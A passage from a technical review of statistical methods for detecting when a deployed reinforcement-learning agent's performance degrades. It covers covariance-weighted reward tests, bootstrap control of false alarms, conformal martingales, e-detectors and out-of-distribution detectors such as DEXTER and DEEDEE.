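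An operator who knows roughly how much a likely fault would lower the reward at each step can put those decreases in a vector δ. Replacing the vector of ones with δ in the derivation above gives the statistic δᵀΣ⁻¹X.

For faults of unknown shape, Greenberg and Mannor propose the partial degradation test, or PDT. It assumes that some unknown share p of the steps falls by ε while the rest stay the same. The likelihood ratio then requires a search over all possible sets of affected steps for the one that minimises

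aᵀΣ⁻¹(X − μ) + ½ε · aᵀΣ⁻¹a,

where a has a 1 at each affected step and a 0 elsewhere. With 40 intervals and p = 0.9 there are 91,390 such sets, and with 1,000 steps there are more than 10¹³⁹. For small ε the second term is small, so the PDT leaves it out, and the search becomes a matter of sorting. The monitor multiplies the deviations X − μ by Σ⁻¹, which gives one number per step, and adds up the numbers for the same step across all episodes in its window. It then sums the lowest share p of these totals and ignores the rest.

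Suppose again that only the second mean reward in the two-step example falls by 2, and that the monitor has ten episodes and a false alarm probability of 5%. A test on the mean detects the fall with probability 71%, the UDT with probability 0.003%, and the PDT with p = 0.5 with probability 98%.

Greenberg and Mannor call the PDT near-optimal because they prove that its power is within order ε of the best possible power. This guarantee is very weak, because a monitor that ignores the data and raises an alarm at random with the false alarm probability α also meets it. That monitor's power is α, and as ε shrinks, the best test's power exceeds α by only an amount of order ε, so the PDT has to be judged by how it performs.

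The choice of p also matters, because p stands for how much of the episode is affected. There is usually no reason to think this share is small. Greenberg and Mannor used p = 0.9, which discards the highest tenth of the totals and keeps most of the information. The PDT resembles the conditional value at risk, a measure of financial risk, but that measure averages the worst few percent of outcomes.

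The third proposal, the mixed degradation test (MDT), runs several tests in parallel and converts each result into a p-value, the probability that a healthy agent would produce a value at least as low. Its statistic is the smallest of these p-values. The main text of the paper lists three components, the mean, Hotelling's test and the PDT, but the appendix on implementation omits Hotelling's test.

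Running tests in parallel requires a stricter threshold for each, but this only modestly increases the number of episodes needed. With two tests, each can use a false alarm probability of 2.5% instead of 5%. By the sample size formula for 90% power, the better of the two then needs 23% more episodes than it would alone. With three tests, the best needs 36% more. In return, running the tests in parallel protects against a fault for which the UDT would need ten times as many episodes as the mean.

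### The 2021 experiments

Greenberg and Mannor trained one agent for each of three simulated tasks with A2C (advantage actor-critic), a standard learning algorithm, and then froze it. For each kind of change to the environment, they did 100 runs, each starting in the normal environment and then switching to the changed one. They applied every test at regular points within the episode, using both a short and a long window of recent episodes.

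| Task | What changed | Tests per episode | Windows, in episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Cost of force, noise in the actions, pole length, pole mass | 20 | 3 and 30 |
| HalfCheetah | Cost of force, mass, gravity | 40 | 5 and 50 |
| Humanoid | Cost of force, leg size | 10 | 3 and 30 |

The experiments compared the UDT, PDT and MDT with the mean, a CUSUM and Hotelling's test. The CUSUM used k = 0.5 and rewards standardised separately at each step. Every threshold was set by resampling whole reference episodes to give a 5% chance of a false alarm over 30 healthy episodes, or 50 in HalfCheetah. The measured false alarm rates were close to 5%.

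In most scenarios the new tests were more powerful, often by a wide margin. They detected every increase in the cost of force in all three tasks and every case of added noise in Pendulum, usually within a few episodes. The three older tests rarely detected these changes. In Pendulum, the test based on the mean did not detect the deterioration even when the cost of force tripled.

The mean misses the tripled force penalty because the change makes almost no difference to the total reward. In the standard Pendulum task, the penalty for force is 0.001 times the squared torque, and the torque can't exceed 2. Tripling the penalty therefore lowers the reward by at most 0.008 per step, or 1.6 over a 200-step episode. A single step with the pole hanging straight down lowers it by 9.9. The UDT detects the change because rewards barely vary while the agent balances the pole, so even a tiny fall stands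 out. Whether an operator wants an alarm for this depends on whether small changes tend to be early signs of larger ones, as Greenberg and Mannor think they can be.

The same property is clearer with a shorter pole. The new tests then raised alarms because rewards fell at the heavily weighted steps, even in cases where the episode's mean reward increased. Such an alarm is false if the goal is to detect a drop in the agent's overall reward, but correct if the goal is to detect any change.

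A longer pole, by contrast, lowered some rewards but slightly raised those at the heavily weighted steps, so the UDT failed. The PDT worked on a comparable problem in HalfCheetah, where stronger gravity affected the steps unevenly, but the differences in weight in Pendulum were too extreme for it. The MDT detected the longer pole because one of its components is the plain mean. It was the only test that did reasonably well in every scenario, and it was never far behind the best of its components.

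Both window lengths were useful in HalfCheetah. The short window quickly detected a 30% increase in the penalty for using force, but only the long window detected a 10% increase.

When Greenberg and Mannor ran single tests instead of repeated ones, the older tests sometimes did better with less data. In some HalfCheetah scenarios, they detected the change more often from the first 100 steps than from one or even ten full episodes. HalfCheetah's rewards are noisiest late in the episode, so adding the later steps makes an early drop harder to detect. The same happens in the opening example, where a test on the mean needs 26 episodes to regain the power it had after the first reward. The UDT and PDT did not have this problem.

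Hotelling's test uses the covariance matrix, but it checks for a change in the mean in any direction, including improvements. With 40 intervals, healthy episodes vary by chance in many directions, and for normal data with known covariance the test needs about four times as many episodes as the UDT to detect a uniform fall in the mean.

None of the six tests weights each reward by its inverse variance while ignoring the correlations. The experiments therefore can't separate the benefit of using the correlations from the benefit of giving noisy steps less weight, which requires estimating only 40 variances instead of a 40 by 40 matrix. The variances differ widely in Pendulum, so much of the gain there may come from the variances alone. The CUSUM is only a partial substitute for the missing test because it divides by the standard deviation instead of the variance. In the example with variances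 1 and 100, dividing by the standard deviation achieves 60% of the best squared drop.

With 100 runs, a measured detection rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is small compared with the differences that Greenberg and Mannor report. Testing only one agent per task is a bigger limitation. Another agent might balance the pole less steadily, which would make its quiet steps noisier and the weights less extreme.

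### Estimating the covariance matrix

The weights come from the inverse of an estimated matrix, and inverting a matrix can magnify its errors. A standard result for normal data gives the average cost. If an analyst estimates the weights from N episodes with b values each, the squared drop in standard deviations is on average (N − b + 1)/N of what exact weights would give. The table compares HalfCheetah's 40 interval averages with its 1,000 separate steps:

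| Reference episodes | Share with 40 intervals | Share with 1,000 separate steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | No inverse |
| 300 | 87% | No inverse |
| 2,000 | 98% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 99.6% | 90% |

An analyst with 10,000 episodes could have used every step separately at a modest loss, but grouping the steps is essential with a few hundred episodes.

Greenberg and Mannor tested how the size of the reference dataset affects single tests in HalfCheetah by repeating them with 100 to 10,000 reference episodes. Even with 100 episodes, the first steps got the largest weights, although some later weights were noisy. Power was similar for all sizes in both scenarios they tried, a 30% larger penalty on force and 10% weaker gravity. Results with 3,000 episodes were almost indistinguishable from those with 10,000. They conclude that 300 episodes are enough to control false alarms reliably in this task.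 They did not repeat this check in the other two tasks, and a task with more intervals would need more episodes.

False alarms are the more serious problem with a small dataset. Estimated weights fit the chance patterns of the episodes they come from, so s varies less in those episodes than it will in new ones. A threshold set from the same episodes is therefore too close to the healthy mean. For normal data with 40 intervals, a nominal 5% test has a false alarm rate of about 17% with 100 reference episodes and 8% with 300. An analyst can avoid this by estimating the weights from one half of the episodes and the threshold from the other half.

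Grouping steps also has a drawback, because all steps in an interval get the same weight. If one interval contained both steps of the opening example, each episode would be reduced to one number and the gain of 25.5 would disappear. Intervals should therefore not span a point where the variance changes sharply, such as the moment when the pole is upright.

Setting the correlations between distant steps to zero can fail if the cut-off is abrupt. Suppose the rewards at three steps each have variance 1, neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.8, and the first and third have a correlation of 0.64. Replacing the 0.64 with 0 produces a matrix with an eigenvalue of −0.13. This implies that some weighted sum of the rewards has a negative variance, which is impossible, so weights computed from the matrix would be meaningless. Reducing the correlations gradually with distance can avoid the problem.

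### Later work

Research on agents that keep learning deals with uneven rewards in other ways. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* mentions a traffic control system by Salkham and Cahill that tracks a moving average of rewards, which gives every reward in the window the same weight. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) looks for the time of a change to decide which past data an agent should learn from. In its simulations, 200 subjects face a new change about every 50 time points, and the measure of success is the reward the updated policy collects. A method can do well by that measure despite an occasional false alarm, because the only harm is that some data is discarded.

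*DARLING* avoids comparing unlike rewards by keeping a separate reward history for each combination of state, action and step of the episode. But even 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps require 800 histories, and a robot whose position and speed vary continuously would hardly ever return to the same state.

The 2026 study by Hafez and colleagues is closer to the original experiments because it also used frozen HalfCheetah agents, though 21 instead of one. They applied eight mild disturbances to each agent, such as 1% noise in the actions or 10% stronger gravity. Their 3-sigma chart of the reward, averaged over windows of 300 steps, detected 44.0% of the disturbances, with a median delay of 184 windows, or about nine episodes. A monitor combining four measures of how well observations and actions predict what happens next detected 89.3%, with a median delay of about two episodes.

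They did not try a covariance-weighted test, so the 44.0% applies only to an unweighted average. They set their limits using windows from all stages of the episode, and the slow start of each run probably widens those limits. They also did not measure false alarms on separate healthy data. About 720 windows follow each disturbance, and any window outside the limits counts as a detection. If the averages were normally distributed and the limits exact, chance alone would put about two of those windows outside the limits for the reward and about eight for the four measures together. For a fair comparison with the UDT, all the monitors would need the same false alarm rate.

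## How can false alarms be limited when the test is repeated during an episode?

In HalfCheetah, Greenberg and Mannor test the rewards 40 times per episode, each time over two windows, one of about five episodes and one of about 50. Over 50 healthy episodes, that makes 40 × 50 × 2 = 4,000 tests. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, an operator would get 200 false alarms on average.

Some monitors in use today do not correct for repeated testing. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies systems in which one language model grades another's answers and a statistical test checks for drift. It describes as the industry standard an uncorrected test that compares a rolling window with a baseline at the 5% level after every observation. In its experiments, this test raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another. The risk of a false alarm grows as the stream gets longer.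 *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that any fixed-sample test, repeated indefinitely, will eventually raise a false alarm even on a stable model.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. Each HalfCheetah test would raise an alarm only if its p-value were below 0.05/4,000 = 0.0000125. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, regardless of how the tests depend on one another.

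The Bonferroni correction is much too strict for overlapping windows. Two neighbouring 50-episode windows share all but 25 of their roughly 50,000 steps, so their tests nearly always produce the same result. A rough calculation for normal data suggests that a threshold of about 0.0005 would be enough, which is the Bonferroni threshold for 100 independent tests rather than the 4,000 that the monitor runs. With the stricter threshold for 4,000 tests, a window would need about 45% more episodes to have the same 90% chance of detecting a given fall.

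### What to resample

Real rewards aren't normally distributed, so an analyst has to find the right threshold by simulating reward streams from a healthy agent. The usual bootstrap does this by drawing single observations at random from the reference data, which loses the dependence between the steps of an episode.

Late in a long episode of the first gait model, the mean of 100 consecutive rewards has 73 times the variance it would have if the rewards were independent. A bootstrap that shuffles the steps removes the dependence between rewards, so it underestimates this variance, and a nominal 5% test based on it gives false alarms about 42% of the time.

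Ignoring the correlation between steps can also make the false alarm rate too low. In the two-step example with variances 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.8, the uniform degradation test (UDT) gives the rewards weights of 1.67 and −0.42. The correlation makes the two weighted rewards partly cancel, so their sum has a variance of 1.25. If the bootstrap draws each step from a different episode, it loses the correlation and the variance rises to 3.47, even if each reward keeps its proper step number. The threshold is then too far from the healthy mean, and the nominal 5% test has a false alarm rate of only 0.3%.

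### The episode bootstrap

Greenberg and Mannor resample whole episodes. They call their method BFAR, for bootstrap for false alarm rate control. In HalfCheetah it works as follows:

1. Draw 100 reference episodes at random, with replacement, and join them into one stream. The first 50 fill the long window and the other 50 represent the monitored period.
2. Run all 4,000 tests on this stream, without stopping at an alarm, and record the smallest p-value.
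3. Repeat the first two steps many times.
4. Use the 5% quantile of the recorded p-values as the threshold for every test. With 1,000 simulated streams, this is roughly the 50th smallest.

By construction, about 5% of the simulated streams would have raised an alarm. The analyst doesn't need to model the dependence, because the episodes keep their correlations and the simulated windows overlap as the real ones will. The method works with any statistic, including a CUSUM, and with several statistics at once.

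The p-values make results from windows of different lengths comparable. For each window length, a second, inner bootstrap builds B healthy samples from whole reference episodes, plus the opening steps of one more if the window ends mid-episode. If c of these samples have a statistic at least as low as the observed one, the p-value is (1 + c)/(1 + B). A test at step 500 therefore compares the observed statistic with those of samples that also end at step 500. HalfCheetah needs only 80 of these bootstrap distributions, which the program stores and reuses.

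The smallest p-value this formula can give is 1/(B + 1). If more than 5% of the simulated streams reach that minimum, the threshold equals the minimum. An alarm requires a p-value below the threshold, so the monitor could then never raise one. With B = 1,000 the minimum is about 0.001, so a monitor that needs a threshold near 0.0005 would probably have this problem. Greenberg and Mannor's program checks for the problem and returns an error if it occurs. The user can then increase B, shorten the period that the guarantee covers, or accept a higher false alarm rate.

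Using one threshold for all tests resembles a rule that Stuart Pocock proposed for clinical trials in 1977. Trial statisticians often avoid this rule because it allows too much of the total false-positive risk in the early tests, when few data are available. An agent in continuous use has no planned last test, so a constant threshold makes more sense.

The calculation took about 30 minutes per task and test statistic on a single processor core. An operator has to do it only once, before deployment. Afterwards, processing thousands of episodes with all six statistics took ten minutes in total.

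### How well it holds

Greenberg and Mannor measured false alarm rates close to 5% using 100 blocks of new episodes per task, recorded in the unchanged environment. Each block contained 50 episodes in HalfCheetah and 30 in Pendulum and Humanoid. With 100 blocks, a measured rate of 5% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, which rules out large errors but not a true rate of 7 or 8%.

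Any bootstrap is weak at handling rare events. Suppose a healthy robot falls once in 1,000 episodes. A reference dataset of 300 episodes has a 74% chance of containing no falls, in which case the simulated streams contain none either. The first fall in live use may then look like a serious fault. A healthy robot has a 4.9% chance of falling within 50 episodes, which could nearly double the false alarm rate. A dataset of 10,000 episodes would contain about ten falls.

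BFAR also uses the same episodes to estimate the test's weights and to set its threshold, which makes false alarms more likely when the dataset is small. Re-estimating the weights in each simulation, as Wu and Apley do with their prediction model, only partly solves this. A resample of the same size as the original dataset contains about 63% of its distinct episodes, so if the simulated live data are drawn from the original dataset, most of them will be episodes already used to estimate the weights.

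### Average run length

BFAR limits the chance of a false alarm in a stated period, whereas most control charts are designed for a stated average run length, the average time until a false alarm. For HalfCheetah, the limit is 5% over 50 episodes. If each episode has the same probability q of a first false alarm, then (1 − q)^50 = 0.95, so q = 0.001025 and the average run length is 1/q, or about 975 episodes. For Pendulum and Humanoid, where the 5% applies to 30 episodes, it is about 585. Someone who runs 100 HalfCheetah robots with this limit should expect a false alarm roughly every ten rounds, if each robot runs one episode per round.

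An average run length can't be converted back into the probability of a false alarm without assuming a constant false-alarm rate. A monitor that raises a false alarm in the first episode half the time, and otherwise after 2,000 episodes, has an average run length of about 1,000. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, therefore also prove that if their procedures guarantee an average run length of γ, the chance of a false alarm within the first m observations is at most m/γ. With one observation per episode, limiting that chance to 5% over 50 episodes requires γ = 1,000, close to the 975 above.

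Some monitors instead limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, which is a much stronger guarantee. Under BFAR's constant rate, the chance of at least one false alarm within 1,000 episodes is 64%. A monitor that limits the chance of ever raising one to 5% runs forever without an alarm in at least 95% of healthy cases, so its average run length is infinite.

### Likelihood ratios for dependent data

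Theorists of quickest change detection look for the procedure with the shortest delay at a given average run length. For independent data with known densities before and after the change, the answer is a CUSUM that adds up log-likelihood ratios. In 1998 Tze Leung Lai extended the theory to dependent data. According to *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), he derived a general lower bound on the delay and showed that a generalised CUSUM is optimal in the minimax sense, which concerns the worst case. It uses conditional densities, so the contribution of each reward is

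log f1(x_t | past) − log f0(x_t | past),

where f0 is the density of the next reward for a healthy agent and f1 is the density after the change. For an episodic signal, "past" means the earlier rewards of the same episode.

In the two-step example, if the first reward is x above its mean, a healthy agent's second reward is on average 1.6x above its own mean. After a uniform fall of 1, the second reward is on average 1.6x + 0.6 above its old mean. If both rewards are 1 below their old means, the first adds 0.5 to the score and the second adds 0.125. The monitor can use each number as soon as the reward arrives.

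When rewards are normal and fall uniformly, this CUSUM accumulates the same weighted sum as the UDT. After the fall, its score rises by an average of I = ½ε² · 1ᵀΣ0⁻¹1 per episode. For a long average run length, the delay is approximately the logarithm of the run length, divided by I. The rate for a chart of returns is smaller by the factor G², so the covariance weights are also an advantage in sequential tests.

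The delay formula is accurate only when false alarms are very rare, and it is rough at ordinary settings. If the weighted sum falls by half a standard deviation per episode, I is 0.125, and for an average run length of 975 the formula gives a delay of 55 episodes. Siegmund's more accurate approximation gives 31.

Lai's approach requires the average log-likelihood ratio to converge. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) explains this condition for his earlier work on sequential tests, where simple convergence is not enough to control the average sample size, so Lai needed a stronger form. The average may never converge within an episode, because Pendulum's quiet steps are far more informative than its noisy ones. It does converge over many i.i.d. episodes, because the total log-likelihood ratios of different episodes are i.i.d.

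The densities are the harder requirement. If the rewards are normal, the densities follow from μ0 and Σ0. Otherwise the analyst has to estimate the distribution of each reward given everything that came before it in the episode, and also specify what that distribution will be after an unknown fault. The post-fault distribution may depend on when the fault occurs, which *Asymptotically Optimal Pointwise and Minimax Quickest Change-point Detection for Dependent Data* (2015) allows. If the fall in the two-step example happens between the steps, the second reward is on average 1 lower than predicted from the first. If the fall had begun one step earlier, the second reward would have been on average 0.6 higher than predicted.

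An analyst who knows the densities only approximately can still use this CUSUM if BFAR sets its threshold. Errors in the densities then reduce the test's power but don't affect the false alarm rate.

### Ranking whole episodes

Conformal test martingales require exchangeability but not densities. Observations are exchangeable if reordering them would not change their joint distribution. I.i.d. observations are always exchangeable, so i.i.d. episodes are too. The steps within a HalfCheetah episode are not exchangeable, because the slow start always comes first.

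The method scores each episode, for example by its return or the UDT's weighted sum. It then ranks the new score among all scores so far, breaking ties at random, and converts the rank into a p-value between 0 and 1. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses the fact that these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed if the observations are exchangeable, whatever the distribution of the scores.

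A tester then bets that the p-values are not uniform, starting with a capital of 1 and multiplying it after each episode by f(p), where f is never negative and averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. One of the bets in that paper is f(p) = 1.5 − p, which raises the capital by 40% when the p-value is 0.1 and lowers it by 40% when the p-value is 0.9. If the agent is healthy, no system of bets makes a profit on average, and Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the capital then has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c. If the tester raises an alarm when the capital reaches 20, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the agent runs.

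The bet determines how quickly the alarm can come. With f(p) = 1.5 − p, the capital grows by at most half per episode, so reaching 20 takes at least eight episodes even if the robot has stopped working. In one of their simulations, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas use a bolder bet, f(p) = 0.15p^(−0.85), which multiplies the capital by at least 377 if an episode is worse than all of 10,000 reference episodes. But this bet loses about two thirds of the capital in a typical healthy episode, so almost none would be left after a few weeks.

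The solution is to restart the betting, which Vovk and colleagues do by dividing the current capital by its value at each earlier time. They raise an alarm when the largest of these ratios, or their sum, exceeds a threshold. Using the largest ratio gives a form of CUSUM, and using the sum gives the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure. Both guarantee an average run length at least as long as the threshold, but neither limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

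These older versions can still be slow to detect a change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give one example in which the original martingale's delay grows in proportion to the time before the change, and another in which the restarted versions' delay grows with the square root of the average run length. Their own method starts a fresh mixture of bets at every observation, and its delay grows only with the logarithm of these quantities. Like Lai's result, this holds in a limit, and it assumes independent observations, which for rewards again means one observation per episode.

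*Betting on Moments* (2026) explains that if the tester can see the full data, every martingale for testing exchangeability is constant and so has no power. The method works only because the bets depend on the p-values alone. The martingale's guarantee therefore doesn't cover an operator who watches the robot and uses what they see to decide when to read the capital. Raising the alarm automatically at a fixed threshold avoids this problem.

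### What happens with dependent observations

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, show that the method can fail badly when the observations aren't exchangeable. They attached a conformal martingale to programs that correct time-series forecasts while running, and set it to a 5% false alarm rate. On artificial exchangeable data, it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On five real data streams, it raised alarms in all 135 runs, with more than 1,000 in some.

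Real streams may contain real changes, so some of those alarms may be correct. A second experiment is more convincing because its data had no drift. Han and Qu fed the whole system artificial data made of a smooth, fixed pattern plus independent noise, and the martingale raised alarms in all 60 runs. The program's own adaptation was enough to make its errors non-exchangeable. Consecutive measurements also shared 95 of their 96 values, much as neighbouring windows of rewards overlap.

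### Evidence that multiplies

An e-value is a more general kind of bet. It is a number, never negative, whose average is at most 1 when nothing has changed. If this still holds for each new e-value given everything that came before it, a monitor can multiply them, and the product is an e-process. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, start a new e-process at every observation and add them all up. With L_n as the latest e-value, the sum follows the simple rule

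M_n = L_n × (M_{n−1} + 1), starting from M_0 = 0.

Raising an alarm when M_n ≥ 1,000 guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000, even if the observations aren't independent or identically distributed. In a healthy process, each observation adds at most 1 to the average of M. Since M is at least 1,000 at the alarm, the average wait must be at least 1,000 observations.

In the first gait model, the return R of a 1,000-step episode lies between 1,000 and 2,000 and has a healthy mean of about 1,820. A possible e-value is

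L = 1 + (1,820 − R)/360.

This e-value averages 1 in healthy episodes. A perfect return of 2,000 halves the evidence, and a return of 1,460 doubles it. If the mean return falls by half a standard deviation, the evidence grows by about 10% per episode, and an alarm takes very roughly 50 episodes. A CUSUM takes about 31 episodes, but its threshold assumes normally distributed returns. The e-value requires only the healthy mean and an upper limit on the return.

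The healthy mean in the formula is estimated from reference data. If the true mean is lower than the value used, the average of L exceeds 1 and the guarantee no longer holds, so the analyst should use a value slightly below the estimate.

Work on other deployed models already groups data in this way. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) monitors credit-risk models by calculating one e-value per month, conditional on that month's count, and multiplying the e-values across months. Each month corresponds to an episode. The choice of unit is essential because an e-detector is reliable only if its e-values are valid. When Han and Qu ran e-detectors on the p-values from their real streams, the e-detectors also raised alarms in all 135 runs, even with thresholds of 100,000.

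### Alarms before the episode ends

When each episode is treated as one observation, conformal martingales and e-detectors are valid for any dependence between its steps. But in their basic form, like a chart of returns, they can't raise an alarm mid-episode. BFAR can, because its simulations include the unfinished windows, but its guarantee is approximate.

An unfinished episode can be tested by ranking it against reference episodes cut off at the same step. If nothing has changed, the first 100 steps of a new episode are exchangeable with the first 100 steps of the reference episodes, so their rank gives a valid p-value. But the 40 p-values from one episode are strongly dependent, so a tester who bets on each in turn can count a single unlucky start as evidence 40 times.

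Betting properly at every step requires e-values that average at most 1 given the earlier steps of the same episode. This requires a model of the next reward given the past, much as Lai's theory does. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) loosens this requirement by letting the model allow a set of distributions for the next observation after each history. The limit on false alarms must hold for every process that stays within those sets. An analyst who is unsure of the conditional distribution can make the sets larger, but a fault that stays inside them will go unnoticed.

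A more efficient solution uses the fact that e-values are never negative. The analyst calculates one e-value from the total reward after 250 steps and others after 500, 750 and 1,000, each based on the healthy mean at that point. Their average is also an e-value, and it will be at least a quarter of the first one. If M stands at 899 and the first e-value is 5, M will reach at least (5/4) × 900 = 1,125 by the end of the episode, so the monitor can raise the alarm at step 250 without weakening the guarantee. But until the later e-values arrive, the first counts for only a quarter of its value, so only a severe fault, or one that has already built up evidence in earlier episodes, will set off the alarm this early.

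## What changes when the signal is observations or state estimates?

Observations remain available after deployment even when rewards don't, and they contain more detail. A robot's joint angles, for example, may show a worn knee long before the robot slows down.

Observations are also a much larger signal than rewards. If each observation consists of d numbers, an episode of length T has dT of them, and their covariance matrix has d²T² entries. HalfCheetah's standard observation has 17 numbers. Averaging the observations within each of 40 intervals still leaves 680 numbers per episode, and their covariance matrix has 231,540 distinct entries, compared with 820 for the reward. The sample covariance matrix can be inverted only if the analyst has more than 680 reference episodes.

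A lower reward is also worse, whereas a joint angle has no inherently bad direction. A monitor of observations therefore usually has to look for changes of any kind, which reduces its power. For normal data with a known covariance, a Hotelling test in 680 dimensions needs about 14 times as many episodes as a test for a shift in the correct direction. The factor was about four for the 40 reward intervals.

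An agent's actions partly determine what it observes next, whereas an image classifier's inputs come from outside, as Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *OOD-RL-Bench*. Observations can therefore shift while rewards stay the same, and the shift may be harmless. If a warehouse manager sends a robot to a different aisle, all its position readings change, and a monitor with reference data from the old aisle will raise an alarm even though the robot works as well as ever.

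### Policies that compensate for faults

Suppose a robot has to stay at position 0 on a line. Its position changes by its action plus random noise with standard deviation 1,

x_{t+1} = x_t + a_t + noise,

its policy is a_t = −0.5x_t, and its reward is −x_t². Then a fault starts pushing the robot by 0.2 at every step. The average position moves to 0.4, where the average action of −0.2 cancels the push. The mean reward drops only from −1.33 to −1.49.

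A one-sided 5% test on the mean position, with limits that allow for the correlation between steps, needs about 210 steps to detect this push with 90% power. The same test on the mean reward needs about 2,300. Halving the push multiplies the number of steps needed by four for position and by about 14 for reward, because the loss of reward is the square of the displacement.

A better policy, one that also added up its past errors and corrected for them, would return the average position to 0. The average action would still be −0.2, so the fault would show only in the actions. Similarly, a thermostat keeps a room warm on a cold day, but the heating uses more gas. Even a fault that doesn't reduce reward can matter, because a motor that already works against a constant push has less force left for the next disturbance.

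Monitoring transitions avoids part of the problem, since a test on them wouldn't raise an alarm just because the robot had moved to another part of the line. The test uses x_{t+1} − x_t − a_t, the part of each movement that the action doesn't explain. This quantity averages 0 before the fault and 0.2 afterwards under either policy, and the test also needs about 210 steps. With a real robot, however, the analyst has to learn from data how the next state depends on the current state and action, and a learned model is unreliable where the robot has never been.

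### When nobody measures the reward

An operator without a measured reward can try to reconstruct it. HalfCheetah's observation includes the forward speed, and the monitor can record the torques, so it can calculate the reward at each step as speed minus effort. However, sensor faults also affect the reconstructed reward. If the speed sensor sticks at its usual value, the reconstructed reward will look normal even if the robot is standing still.

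A 2024 workshop paper, *Bayesian Online Non-Stationary Detection for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a substitute for the reward, called hindsight approximate reward, for applications in which feedback is missing or late. It uses only states and actions. The paper combines it with a Bayesian detector that tracks the agent's performance as data arrive, and reports that this detected a range of changes in control tasks. Such a substitute again gives the operator a single number per step, and possibly a direction of change that indicates worse performance. But it can only replace the reward if it falls when the true reward falls, which an operator can check in a simulator, where both are available.

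The agent's value estimate is another way to reduce an observation to one number related to reward. Most research on observations uses neither method and instead looks for any departure from the training data, a task called out-of-distribution detection.

### Faults that last

Haider and colleagues developed a well-known detector of this kind in 2023, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM). Several neural networks predict the next state from the current state and action, and the anomaly score is the difference between the predicted and actual next states. PEDM scores one step at a time.

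Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that earlier benchmarks leave out many real faults because they mostly used independent noise or constant changes such as altered gravity. Dust on a camera lens, for example, causes a series of similar errors.

To test the argument, they change the correlation of the noise but not its size. In their simplest benchmark, the true state is constant and the agent observes only noise. The noise is independent until a random moment, after which each value is 0.95 times either the previous value or the one two steps back, plus a new random term.

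On independent noise with variance 1, a one-step detector's best prediction of the next value is always the mean, and its squared error averages 1. After the switch, a detector trained on the old noise still predicts the mean. The noise still has variance 1, so the squared error has the same distribution as before, and no threshold on it can separate the new noise from the old.

The experimental results are consistent with this. The usual measure in this literature is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen step after the change gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen step before it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. PEDM got 0.51 and 0.50 for the two kinds of correlated noise.

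A window of ten steps contains the evidence. If the noise is independent with variance 1, the mean of ten values has variance 0.1. If neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.95, the variance of the mean is 0.85, by the same formula that explained the false alarms on charts of averages. Correlation in healthy rewards causes those false alarms, but here it is a sign of a fault.

### DEXTER

DEXTER, the detector that Nasvytis and colleagues propose, uses such windows. For each number in the observation, it takes the last ten values and computes hundreds of features from them, such as the median, the number of peaks and the autocorrelations. A separate isolation forest for each number then scores these features. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the training data at random values, and a point that ends up alone after few splits is probably unusual. DEXTER averages the scores from all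 the forests.

The main benchmarks add noise to the agent's observations or to the state itself in simple simulated tasks, such as Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Reacher (moving an arm to a target). Nasvytis and colleagues chose three noise levels that cut the return by about 1%, 25% and 50%, and trained an agent at each level with independent noise. They compared DEXTER with PEDM and two statistical detectors that look for changes in many data streams at once. DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 17 of 18 settings with noisy observations and 11 of 12 with noisy states.

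On the older benchmarks of constant faults, DEXTER beat PEDM on nine of ten minor faults, while PEDM beat DEXTER on nine of ten severe ones. A severe fault produces a large prediction error at once, so a detector doesn't need to wait for a window. Surprisingly, DEXTER usually scored lower on the severe version of a fault than on the minor version. In Cartpole, this may be because the pole falls so soon that most windows still contain mainly healthy steps.

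An AUROC doesn't set an alarm threshold, so DEXTER+C feeds the scores into a CUSUM and sets a threshold from the highest sums in held-out healthy episodes, aiming for false alarms in 1% of healthy episodes. In the published pseudocode, the live monitor resets the sum to zero but the calibration doesn't. Resetting can only raise the highest sum, so the true false alarm rate is above 1%. If the sum behaves like a random walk, the rate is about 2%.

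When the observations were pure noise, DEXTER+C took 20 steps on average to detect the first kind of correlation and 28 to detect the second. PEDM with the same kind of CUSUM didn't detect either within the 200-step limit.

### DEEDEE

DEXTER is slow because it computes 794 features for every window. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, keep the isolation forests and reduce the features to two. One is the mean of the window. The other measures how similar the latest value x_w is to the other values in the window:

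s × exp(−d/σ²), where d = Σ (x_w − x_i)², for i = 1 to w − 1.

The constants s and σ set the sensitivity, and someone has to tune σ, a step DEXTER doesn't require. Training on 45 episodes took about two seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER and four minutes for PEDM.

The table gives the average AUROC in Cartpole and Reacher over twelve settings for each kind of correlated noise, and over five severe constant faults in Reacher.

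| Detector | Correlated noise in observations | Correlated noise in states | Severe constant faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| DEXTER | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| DEEDEE | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| DEEDEE with the mean only | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

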